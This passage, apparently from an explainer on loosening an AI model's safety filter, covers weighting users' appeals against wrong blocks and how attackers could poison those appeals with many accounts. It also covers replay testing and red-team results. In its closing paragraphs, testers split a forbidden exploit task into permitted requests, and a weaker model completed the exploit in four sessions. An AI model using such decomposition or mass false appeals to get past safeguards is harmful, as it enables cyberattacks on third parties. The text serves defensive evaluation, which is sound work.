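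To calculate these weights, the deployer must first review a random sample from each group, and it must repeat the review when appeal habits change. The weighted estimates are also noisy. If group B files no appeals one day and four the next, its estimate goes from zero to 300. Even a month of about 60 appeals leaves a margin of error of around 25%. The weights are more useful for training, where they stop group A's cases from dominating. They also make group B attractive to attackers, since one false appeal there counts as much as nearly ten in group A.

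That makes it important to limit each account's influence. Bursztein suggests capping the number of examples one user can contribute, or giving each further report less weight. If an account's second report counts for half, its third for a third and so on, 100 reports count as about 5.2. An attacker's 5,000 reports, 100 from each of 50 accounts, would then count as about 260, which is still far more than the 28 justified appeals a day.

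A cap of one report per account would reduce the attacker's weight to 50, but attackers can open or buy more accounts. Bursztein says rate limits have helped create a black market in accounts. The cap also undercounts honest users with the most wrong blocks. An engineer who reports 20 wrong blocks would count the same as someone who reports one.

Every time the deployer loosens the filter, it should check how much more harm gets through. Random samples of ordinary traffic are nearly useless for this. If missed harmful requests rose from 50 to 70 a day, a sample of 20,000 passes would contain about 1.4 on average instead of one. The deployer can learn much more by replaying old traffic and reading only the requests that the new filter allows and the old one blocked. In the two-group example, there would be 180 harmless requests plus any harmful ones, and one reviewer could read them in about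 15 hours.

Replay doesn't show what attackers will do once they find the looser filter, so the deployer also needs people or models to attack it. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic used an automated attacker that could send 400 requests per task, see when the filter blocked it, and go back to an earlier point to try something else. The new filters held up about as well as Fable 5's. Trajectory Labs, an outside testing firm, spent roughly 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests without getting a working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone.

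In ten sessions, its testers split a forbidden task into smaller requests that the policy allows, such as fixing a flaw or explaining how a type of vulnerability works. Four of those sessions ended with a working exploit after a less capable model supplied the missing steps. A test that scores each request against the new policy would count those answers as correct passes, so the deployer also has to test whether attackers can combine them.
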